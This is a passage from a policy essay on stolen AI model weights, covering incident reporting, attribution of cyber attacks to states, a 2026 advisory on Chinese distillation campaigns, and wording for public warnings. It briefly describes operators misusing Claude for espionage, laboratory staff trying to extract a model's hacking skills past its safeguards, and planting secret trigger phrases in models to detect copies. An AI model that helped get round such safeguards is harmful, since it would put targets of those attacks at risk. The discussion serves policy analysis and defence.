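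Confidentiality makes the lower reporting threshold tolerable for companies. CIRCIA already exempts reports from public-records requests. Much like the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, it also stops agencies from punishing a company on the basis of its report alone.

Critics of broad reporting duties object that false alarms would overwhelm officials, but the workload from AI developers alone could be manageable. Suppose 20 developers each find 25 unexplained transfers a year, and two of the 500 are thefts. If each report takes an official three days to check, seven people could handle them all. The objection is much stronger against CIRCIA as a whole, since CISA's proposal covered more than 300,000 organisations. Even with a manageable workload, officials may stop reading carefully when 249 of every 250 reports are false alarms, and companies afraid of fines will tend to report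 everything.

The rule could reduce false alarms by covering only transfers that the developer still can't explain after 72 hours of checking. If that removed nine in ten false alarms, about 52 reports would remain, and one in 26 would be a real theft. But the developer might also explain away a real theft, for example if an engineer guessed that the transfer was a backup. The rule should therefore require a record that confirms the explanation, such as an entry in the backup schedule.

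Developers should also need to file only one report, with a federal office whose staff have security clearances. Sending the same suspicion to California, New York, Illinois and the EU as well would create four more places where a rival could find it. California and New York already let their officials accept an equivalent federal report in place of their own, although New York requires a copy. However, the federal rule must be intended to address catastrophic risks from AI, so CIRCIA may be too general to qualify.

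## How much evidence a government needs before it publicly blames a state

A developer can report a theft without knowing who did it, but a government that openly blames another state, which officials call public attribution, has to know which machines the thief used, who was operating them, and whether a government was responsible for those people. Establishing one of these facts may not help establish the next. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers, partly through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Some officials suspected Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

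### From a machine to a government

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), the best-known account of how cyber attacks are attributed, Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued that attribution is a matter of degree. Technical specialists establish how an intrusion happened, analysts compare it with what they know about particular groups and their motives, and political leaders decide whom to hold responsible. How much certainty the leaders need depends on what they plan to do with the finding.

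The trail from a machine often ends quickly. In the invented case, network records show that the data went to a rented server abroad. The hosting company may know who paid for the server and the address the customer connected from, but that address may belong to another rented server or a stranger's hacked router. Investigators then have to start again, perhaps in a country whose police won't help.

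Investigators identify a group by its habits. They compare the code, servers, working hours, language of stray comments and choice of targets with those of earlier intrusions. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation that used Claude. The evidence included a Russian-speaking operator with the handle "JackPoterz" and a list of more than 20 targets, concentrated in Ukraine and Europe, among them ministries and drone makers. Anthropic called its attribution "consistent with" public reports linking the operation to Midnight Blizzard (Microsoft's name for Cozy Bear), a weaker claim than having identified the group independently.

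Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was responsible, because few others could afford to hire the people it required. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide to who is behind an operation, since individuals using AI can run campaigns that recently required a skilled team. An expertly executed theft of model weights is therefore much weaker evidence of a state's involvement than it would have been in 2020.

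Evidence about a government's role is the hardest kind to get and to publish. Motive is weak evidence because several states would like a frontier model. The best evidence is usually an intercepted order or a source who heard the order given, and an agency can rarely reveal either.

Each step in the attribution also adds doubt. Suppose that, if the laboratory in the invented case has the weights, there is an 80% chance that state hackers took them. The other 20% covers criminals who sold a copy and an insider whom the laboratory bribed without government direction. If state hackers took the weights, suppose there is a 90% chance that the government ordered the theft.

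| Claim | On the present evidence | After a positive fingerprint test |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory holds the weights | 31% | 96% |
| State hackers took them | 25% | 77% |
| The government ordered the theft | 22% | 69% |

Even when a test makes it almost certain that a suspect possesses the weights, the accusation against the government is still only "likely" on the American scale. Officials who have just seen a 96% result will find it easy to forget this difference.

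### What international law requires

The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as its army or intelligence services, and for those of a private group acting on its instructions or under its direction or control.

State control is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this support did not make it responsible for their abuses. To be responsible, it would have needed effective control of the operations in which the rebels committed the abuses. By that standard, a government isn't responsible for a laboratory's theft merely because it funds the laboratory, let alone because it knew about the theft.

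It isn't clear that stealing weights breaks international law, which has no general ban on peacetime espionage. The closest commitment is a political one from 2015, when the United States and China each promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking for trade secrets to give their companies a commercial advantage. A government that knew about a theft but didn't support it would not have broken that promise.

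UN groups of government experts, with American, British, Chinese and Russian members, warned in 2015 and again in 2021 that tracing an operation to a state's territory may be insufficient to blame the state. Both groups agreed that accusations of wrongful acts "should be substantiated", but didn't specify how much evidence that takes or who should see it.

The American and British governments have said that no law obliges them to publish their evidence when they blame another state. Brian Egan, the US State Department's legal adviser, said so in 2016, and Jeremy Wright, the British attorney general, did in 2018. Egan added that a state judges the facts for itself and need only be reasonable, not certain. But if a state accuses the wrong country and retaliates by breaking an obligation it owes that country, which lawyers call a countermeasure, the retaliation is itself unlawful.

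Kristen Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, argues that international law should require accusers to publish enough evidence for others to check or corroborate the claim. John Davis and colleagues at RAND (2017), in *Stateless Attribution*, suggested an independent consortium of technical experts and academics, with no government members. They all worry that if the public can't check accusations, true ones will be hard to tell from invented ones, and states will learn little about what conduct other states consider unacceptable.

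The main objection to a publication rule is that it would protect the most careful attackers, because the only evidence against them may come from a source that a government can't expose. An independent body would have no such sources, and the accused could reject its findings. Syria and Russia rejected such findings in 2020, when investigators from the international chemical weapons watchdog blamed the Syrian air force for attacks with sarin and chlorine. But an inquiry can still be useful if it persuades governments that are undecided about joining sanctions.

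The case for an independent body is stronger for theft of model weights than for most hacking, because outside experts could check part of the accusation without seeing any intelligence. They could compare a rival's published weights with the developer's, or test the rival's model with the developer's secret phrases, and then report whether the rival has a copy. They couldn't establish who took it, so the government would still have to ask others to trust it on that point.

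### Sony, NotPetya and the Olympics

None of the best-known precedents involved AI models, but readers can compare what governments showed at the time with what came out later.

| Attack | First public evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | A short FBI summary of shared code, servers and tools | Detailed US criminal complaint in 2018 |
| NotPetya, 2017 | None from the British or American governments when they blamed Russia in February 2018 | Detailed US indictment in 2020 |
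| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | Clues in the code that pointed to North Korea | Researchers exposed the main clue as a fake, and the 2020 indictment named Russian officers |

In November 2014, hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and leaked its email, shortly before the studio was due to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI said it had enough information to conclude that the North Korean government was responsible, but that it was withholding some evidence to protect sources and methods. Several security researchers were unconvinced, because criminals share code and servers, and one firm blamed a former Sony employee. In January the FBI's director, James Comey, added that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide IP addresses that only North Koreans used. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korea's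 networks for years, which would explain why the government was confident and why it withheld evidence.

The 179-page complaint that prosecutors unsealed in 2018 was far more persuasive. It traced email and social media accounts that the attackers had used against Sony and other victims, and charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. Little of this was public when the United States imposed sanctions on 2 January 2015, two weeks after accusing North Korea.

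The NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program in June 2017 and caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide, by the White House's estimate. In February 2018 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, which on the British scale means a probability of at least 95%. The White House blamed the Russian military the same day, without saying how likely this was. Neither published technical evidence, though the security firm ESET had already linked the attack to a group known for hacking Ukraine's power grid. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, and said which of them had written parts of the malware.

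The accusation also had a side effect on insurance that might matter to an AI developer's lawyers. Some insurers refused to pay NotPetya claims on the ground that the attack was an act of war. The drug company Merck had to go to court over its claim, and won.

Both accusations have held up well, but this is weak evidence about uncertain cases, because governments probably went public when they were most sure. The later evidence came from the accusers themselves, and no court has tried the people charged.

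The Olympic Destroyer malware shows the risk of blaming a state too quickly. It disrupted the websites, Wi-Fi and ticketing of the Winter Olympics in South Korea during the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. Part of it resembled code from Lazarus, the North Korean group that researchers blame for the Sony attack, and other fragments resembled Chinese groups' tools. The security firm Kaspersky found a seemingly perfect match with Lazarus in a hidden header that records which programming tools built a file. But the header listed a much older tool than the one that had produced the rest of the file, because someone had copied the header from Lazarus's malware to mislead investigators.

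The forgery fooled people who relied on resemblance alone. A rival's model can also resemble an American one for innocent reasons, and a third party could train a model to imitate a developer's refusals and odd mistakes. Faking a match across billions of individual weights without having the original would be much harder.

### The advisory of 8 September 2026

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026, AA26-251A) is the most detailed recent American accusation in this field, though it concerns distillation, not stolen weights. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) notes that it gives more detail than earlier accusations, including the White House memo of April.

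The claims in it differ a good deal in how the agencies word and support them:

| Claim | Wording | Support offered with it |
|---|---|---|
| The companies extracted billions of tokens from American models | Stated as fact | For DeepSeek and Moonshot, lists of the models and skills they targeted |
| Distillation is the core of their strategy | Stated as fact | An inference from the campaigns' scale and sophistication |
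| DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million is misleading | Stated as fact | A footnote to DeepSeek's own report, for the figure |
| Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 | Stated as fact | None |
| The Chinese government knew | "Likely", twice | None |

The agencies use a word of probability only when they say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. On the American intelligence scale, "likely" means 55 to 80%, so they allow up to a 45% chance that it didn't know. They don't allege that it ordered or controlled the campaigns. The advisory therefore blames companies and stops well short of holding China legally responsible. Readers could easily miss this distinction in a document from three security agencies.

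The footnote confirms that DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek distilled anything. DeepSeek's report also said that the figure covered only the final training run of its V3 model, not earlier research and experiments.

The claim about the companies' core strategy needs evidence from inside those companies. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. They could still matter greatly late in training, but the token count alone can't show that.

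Some details in the agencies' account don't fit together. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1's first release in January 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out only at the end of September. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant those versions and dated the campaign loosely. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to use. The central accusation could still be true, but these slips give the accused something to attack and make readers wonder how carefully the agencies checked the rest.

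### What Anthropic's own disclosure adds

Anthropic published its own account the same month. It attributes campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories "with high confidence", and it gives numbers.

| Company | Named in the advisory | Exchanges Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Yes | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
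| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Yes | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | No | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Yes | No total |
| SenseTime | No | No total |
| StepFun | Yes | Not among the seven |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average. The Alibaba total replaces a smaller one. In June, Anthropic told senators about nearly 29 million exchanges from 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The two periods overlap, so the two figures can't be added together.

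The disclosure is most convincing where it explains how a laboratory revealed its own involvement. Anthropic reports that Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. These requests contained questions that people had typed into Moonshot's product, so they are much better evidence of who was behind the accounts than an internet address. Anthropic also reports that Zhipu's staff tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, gave up, and switched to models whose safeguards they thought were weaker.

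Anthropic is the company best placed to confirm the government's most specific claim, that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, but its account offers little support for the claim and doesn't confirm it. Anthropic says that only one of its misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos, and it describes attempts on Fable in Zhipu's case. It says Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models. The agencies may have separate intelligence for the claim, and Anthropic published only selected cases.

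Five companies appear on both lists, but the overlap may not be fully independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares what it finds with the authorities. The government also listed StepFun, which suggests that it had at least one other source, perhaps another American developer.

Outsiders also can't check most of Anthropic's evidence. Its report gives only totals, methods and examples for distillation, whereas for an unrelated network of fake dating apps it publishes domains and a server address that anyone can look up. A neutral auditor with access to a sample of the logs could settle many doubts without publishing customers' data.

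Anthropic doesn't attribute the distillation campaigns to the Chinese government, though it has blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the 2025 attacks that used Claude Code. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic also had "high confidence" in that attribution.

### What China and the companies answered

Stan reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba also did not respond when the state-run Global Times asked it in June about Anthropic's earlier accusation. This silence is poor evidence either way, because lawyers often advise clients not to comment.

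China's government replied within a day. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded while saying she hadn't read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). In a longer reply, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the Commerce Ministry said the allegations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis", called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

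In July the ministry flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while calling the practice widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. In September its emphasis shifted, and it spent most of its answer defending distillation. It didn't address the claim that the Chinese government knew.

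The ministry's charge of double standards is only partly fair. American companies do distil Chinese models, but the makers of many of those models publish the weights and allow others to build on them. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the accused companies allegedly used false identities to get it. The ministry replies that such geographic limits are themselves unfair. Its legal argument is stronger. A Chinese compliance specialist says in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) that neither country's law clearly defines distillation, and a breach of a company's terms of use isn't a breach of international law by a state.

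The agencies' advisory gave details that can be checked, such as which models each company targeted and for what purpose. Chen and Li (2026), in the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, therefore go too far in complaining that it "provided no evidence". But these details are not proof by themselves, and a reader without the logs has to take most of them on trust.

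### Why distillation is easier to attribute than weight theft

Someone distilling a model has to query the developer's service repeatedly. Each query leaves a record of the account, time, payment and text, and a campaign leaves millions of these records. A thief who copies weights may leave evidence of only one unexplained transfer, and everything that would identify the recipient happens where the developer can't see it.

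The developer can also watch how a distiller reacts. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic was following the accounts before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could compare the skills MiniMax was trying to copy with those of the finished model. NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful. A developer could use the same method to plant a harmless quirk and see whose next model has it.

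Account records can still mislead. Anthropic found that some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several laboratories use the same resellers. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so a laboratory can distil Claude without querying it. The records lead to a company, and Anthropic did not use them to attribute the activity to a state.

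When model weights are stolen, an agency may recognise a state's hackers from their tools but not know which laboratory, if any, received the file. The agency's knowledge would also come from sources it can't publish, whereas a developer can describe its own logs without endangering anyone.

The closest substitute for account logs is a secret phrase that the developer has trained its model to answer with a specific reply. If the rival's model gives the same reply, the developer can publish the phrase without mentioning an informer, and anyone with access to that model can repeat the test. The rival could then train that response away, so the developer should plant several phrases and reveal them one at a time. A positive test would justify saying publicly that the rival laboratory almost certainly has a copy of the weights, but accusing its government of ordering the theft would need separate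 evidence.

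## Telling the public about an unproved suspicion

A government could announce that someone may have a stolen copy of an American model without naming the laboratory, the country or the company. It then wouldn't have to prove who was responsible, but it would still have to decide whether to tell the public about a theft that, in the hypothetical case, probably never happened.

### Reasons to publish

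The public bears much of the risk. In the earlier example, people outside the company would have suffered $60 million of the $100 million in harm that a warning could prevent. People have a claim to know about dangers they face, but most could do nothing with the news that there is a 31% chance an unnamed laboratory has a copy of an unnamed model. As voters, though, they could press for better security at AI companies, and for that they need to know how often agencies suspect thefts much more than they need the details of any one case.

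Security staff at a hospital or a power company could do more with the news. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, each week of notice gives them another week to patch. But they need to know what attackers can now do, and it hardly matters to them whether the attackers stole the model, distilled it or downloaded something similar. Their need for time is a good reason for a government to warn about the capability, which it can do without mentioning a theft.

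Some officials would publish because they expect the suspicion to leak anyway. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. Suppose each of them has a 0.5% chance of telling a journalist in any month. The chance of a leak within a year is then 38% if eight people know and 91% if 40 do. An agency that has briefed the developer, two other agencies and an ally should therefore have a statement ready, but it doesn't have to publish it before a leak.

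Secrecy also lets officials use a suspicion selectively. An official who wants tougher export controls can mention it to a reporter, and one who wants a trade deal can keep quiet, without outsiders knowing. Axios pointed out that the White House accused Chinese companies of distillation in April 2026 while President Trump was preparing for a trip to Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions. No public evidence shows that the trip affected the timing, but nobody outside the government can rule it out. However, officials can be just as selective if they decide case by case what to publish. A rule set in advance for when they must publish and update would do more to prevent this than leaving disclosure to their discretion.

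### Reasons to keep quiet

The strongest reason for silence is the danger to sources. Jones (2026), in *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College study of American disclosures about the war in Ukraine, points out that each published report shows an adversary which person or organisation the United States is watching, however carefully officials vet it. Leaving out the laboratory's name doesn't remove this danger, because a laboratory that has stolen weights will recognise itself. A statement that doesn't name the laboratory is therefore most dangerous to the source when the suspicion is correct, especially if the laboratory keeps its model private and no outsider could have noticed its resemblance to the stolen one.

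Publication could also increase the pressure to race. If people believed that a rival had caught up by theft, developers might argue for releasing their next model sooner and testing it less. The sensible response is to improve security first, because faster development also helps a thief who still has access. Officials can say so when they publish, but they can't control what politicians conclude. Nobody has measured how much publication would add to the pressure to race.

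A developer named in a public statement could lose customers over a theft that probably didn't happen, and other developers would become less willing to cooperate with the agencies. Leaving out the name gives limited protection because there are few frontier developers. Journalists will ask each of them, and the only one that refuses to answer will probably be the one that had a classified briefing. The developers could prevent this by agreeing in advance never to comment on whether they have received a government warning.

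A published suspicion is also hard to take back. Suppose the source later reports that the "model files" were only a few gigabytes. The agency can lower its estimate, but many people who saw the first headline won't see the correction. Governments have revised published judgments upwards. On 5 January 2021 American agencies called the SolarWinds intrusion "likely of Russian origin", and on 15 April the Biden administration blamed the SVR with high confidence, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021). In the same call, officials had to explain a much weaker judgment that the public had already heard about.

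### The Russian bounties

In late June 2020 the New York Times reported that American intelligence had assessed that Russia's military intelligence service had paid Taliban-linked militants to kill coalition troops in Afghanistan. The Washington Examiner's *Biden administration says intelligence community has ‘low to moderate confidence’* (2021) recalls that Joe Biden repeatedly used the story against Trump in that year's election campaign. Nearly ten months after the leak, Biden's own officials told reporters that the agencies had "low to moderate confidence" that Russian officers had encouraged such attacks, including with money. They said that the judgment relied partly on detainees' statements, that intelligence was hard to gather in Afghanistan, and that they weren't tying that day's sanctions to the judgment.

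The Dispatch's *The Russia Bounty Story Was Always Murky* (2021) asks why the bounty report drew so much attention when agencies receive information of this quality all the time. One likely reason is that the public saw it without the hundreds of other reports that analysts see. A leaked suspicion about stolen weights would probably draw the same attention.

In April, the officials explained the quality of the evidence well but gave no probability, so readers couldn't tell whether the agencies thought the story 55% or 90% likely. An agency that wants to correct a leak has to say both how good the evidence is and how likely it thinks the story is.

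### The Iraq estimate

In 2002, a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force against Iraq, the CIA released an unclassified version of the intelligence estimate of the country's weapons, without the caveats in the classified version. Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared the two versions in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). The public one dropped "we judge" or "we assess" from five of the main findings. For example, where the classified text read "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of chemical agents, the public text stated this as fact. The public version also left out a box of confidence levels and the names of the agencies that disagreed, and it added that Iraq might use biological weapons "potentially against the US Homeland". Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

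Officials told Senate investigators that they had removed "we" purely for style, because the paper was going to represent the whole government and it wasn't clear who "we" would be, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said that the changes all made Iraq look more dangerous. That was slightly too strong, since Mathews and Miller found some that did the opposite, such as the removal of a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered weapons. But the officials' explanation is almost as worrying as deliberate deception would have been, because it means an editor could turn a judgment into a fact just by tidying the prose. "We assess that" was the wrong place to put the uncertainty, because the sentence still works when the phrase is cut.

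Officials had another reason for keeping disagreements between agencies out of unclassified papers. If Iraq learned that some American experts thought its aluminium tubes were for rockets, it could use that as a cover story. The same concern is a weak reason to withhold other explanations for a suspected weight theft, because any suspected laboratory would think of distillation first.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale with the distillation advisory of September 2026, which accused six companies and said only that China's government was "likely" aware. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) leaves both the companies and the word "likely" out of its headline. Anyone who read only the headline would think the agencies had accused the state, though "China" may only be shorthand for Chinese companies.

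### The warnings about Ukraine

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American and British governments published unusually detailed intelligence about its plans. In December 2021 an American official described preparations for an offensive with about 175,000 troops. Later disclosures included a Russian plan to fake a video as a pretext for war. Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, concludes that the campaign helped the allies respond faster and may have spoiled some of Russia's pretexts, although it didn't stop the invasion. French and German officials were sceptical at first, partly because they remembered the American claims about Iraq that had lost their caveats in 2002, and partly because the Americans wouldn't show them all the intelligence they had.

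The disclosures about Ukraine are the best precedent for openness, but three of the conditions that helped are missing when a government suspects weight theft. First, outsiders could check some of the claims about Ukraine against commercial satellite images and Russian soldiers' posts on social media. Harrington (2022) observed in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond* that all these sources together gave the public an exceptionally coherent picture. Satellite images can't show that a file was stolen. Second, the invasion proved the main claim right within weeks, whereas a past theft may never come to light. Third, American officials said they had penetrated Russia's leadership, spy services and military at many points, so losing one source would have hurt them less. The agency in the hypothetical case has only one source, a junior employee.

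The closest substitute for satellite images as public evidence would be a secret phrase that outsiders could try on the rival's model to check for theft. Without one, the government would be asking the public to trust its claim. Jones expects governments to keep publishing intelligence occasionally but doesn't think the practice will become normal.

### The origin of COVID-19

American agencies were much more careful in 2021, when they published their conflicting views on where COVID-19 came from. In ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural infection from an animal, with low confidence. One favoured a laboratory incident, with moderate confidence, and analysts at three others couldn't agree. The summary attributes the split mainly to how the agencies weighed the intelligence and the science, and lists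 evidence that might change their minds, such as information about the earliest cases. A more detailed 17-page report followed two months later, according to CBS News' *Intelligence agencies unlikely to find origins of COVID-19 without cooperation from China*.

This careful wording didn't end the political fight. In January 2025 the CIA began to favour a laboratory origin, with low confidence and no new intelligence. Fortune (2025) reports that the Biden administration had asked for the review, but John Ratcliffe released it two days after he was sworn in as the agency's director. *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (IANS, 2026) reports that Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, published documents in June 2026 and said they showed that the health official Anthony Fauci had influenced the assessments.

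A published suspicion about stolen weights could stay open just as long, because the decisive evidence may be in another country that doesn't want to share it. The 2021 summary is still the best model for how to write one. Anyone who had read it could see in 2025 that one agency had changed its mind without new evidence. If the agencies had published a single merged verdict, the CIA's shift would have looked like a response to new evidence.

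### Options between silence and a statement

Defenders would get most of the benefit from a general warning about what attackers may be able to do. The government could advise hospitals and power companies to prepare for attackers whose AI can find software flaws as well as the best restricted model can. This advice is sound whether or not anyone stole the model, because open models have tended to catch up within a year. The government should issue such a warning on a fixed schedule after every major release. If it did so only after a suspected theft, the rival would soon notice the pattern and learn that it was under suspicion.

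An annual report on attempted and suspected thefts would serve voters better, and it could support a firmer claim than any single case can. Suppose agencies are investigating six suspicions and give each a 30% chance of being a real theft. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 88%. The agencies could then publish that a theft has very likely happened without identifying any company or source. However, the same mistaken assumption could have inflated all six estimates. If the true figure were 15% each, the chance of at least one theft would be 62%. And in a year with only one suspicion, an annual total would do little to hide the company or source involved.

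Closed briefings let legislators question the analysts without alerting the rival. They also make it harder for a government to use the intelligence selectively, since a committee that has heard the 31% estimate can object when a minister speaks as if the theft were certain. But members of Congress could read the classified Iraq estimate before voting on the war, and by most accounts few did. Legislators who notice that a public statement contradicts a briefing may not be free to reveal it. Each briefing also increases the number of people who could leak.

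Delaying a public statement protects a source by giving them time to leave the laboratory, and gives the developer time to close the security gap. CSET similarly thinks a government may want to stay ambiguous for a while about what frontier models can do. It also warns that too much secrecy would breed mistrust abroad and prevent civil society from responding. As with a withheld private warning, a delay needs an end date, and a senior official must sign any extension.

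The government could also ask an independent body to review the evidence. After the Iraq war, Britain's Butler inquiry called for a clearer separation between assessment and advocacy when governments use intelligence in public. A few reviewers with security clearances could help keep the two separate by comparing each public statement with the classified judgment before the statement is released. They would probably have caught the missing "we assess" quickly. Such a body has to exist before the dispute starts. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, a January 2025 intelligence memo described plans for an independent study of COVID-19's origins, but it isn't clear that anyone carried it out.

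### A statement for the invented case

On the present evidence, the government shouldn't publish anything specific about the invented case. The risk to the one source is high, outsiders can't check the claim, and a general warning would give defenders nearly everything they could use. It should still write a statement now, in case the suspicion leaks:

> In one case we are investigating, there is about a 30% chance that a foreign organisation has a stolen, working copy of an American company's AI model, so it probably does not have one. Our evidence is limited, and this figure could rise or fall. We will publish an update by 1 March, even if nothing has changed.

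| Words | Reason for them |
|---|---|
| In one case we are investigating, | The estimate covers one suspicion. The chance that anyone has stolen any American model is higher. |
| there is about a 30% chance that | As in a private warning, a rounded number is clearer than "unlikely". Unlike "we assess that", these words can't be cut without breaking the sentence. |
| a foreign organisation | This could be a laboratory, a company or a criminal group, so it accuses no government. |
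| has | The organisation may have bought the copy from the thief. |
| a stolen, working copy of | Distillation doesn't produce one, so these words keep the two apart. |
| an American company's AI model, | Few readers know what weights are. The company's name would harm it and help nobody else. |
| so it probably does not have one. | Some readers will see "30%" and "stolen" and assume the worst. |
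| Our evidence is limited | This is a plainer way to say "low confidence". |
| and this figure could rise or fall, | Limited evidence isn't a reason to think the figure too high. |
| so we will publish a new one by 1 March, | A fixed date stops officials from choosing a convenient moment. |
| even if nothing has changed. | The rival can't take the existence of an update as a sign that the source has reported again. |

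The agency that made the estimate should sign the statement, so that nobody has to wonder who "we" are and tidy the word away.

The statement leaves out the 60% chance of distillation, although a warning to the developer should include it. Mentioning distillation in public would prompt people to look for two models that resemble each other, and they might soon name both companies. The statement is still true without the figure, but some readers will assume that nothing happened if the weights weren't stolen. If journalists have already named the companies, the agency should add the 60% figure.

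The promised update could expose a source. If the estimate jumped from 30% to 80%, the rival would know that the agency had learned something important, and might guess from whom. An agency that can't safely publish its new estimate should say that it is withholding one. If it kept repeating "about 30%" after its analysts had stopped believing that figure, it would protect the source for a while, but if the truth came out, people would have good reason to doubt every later estimate.
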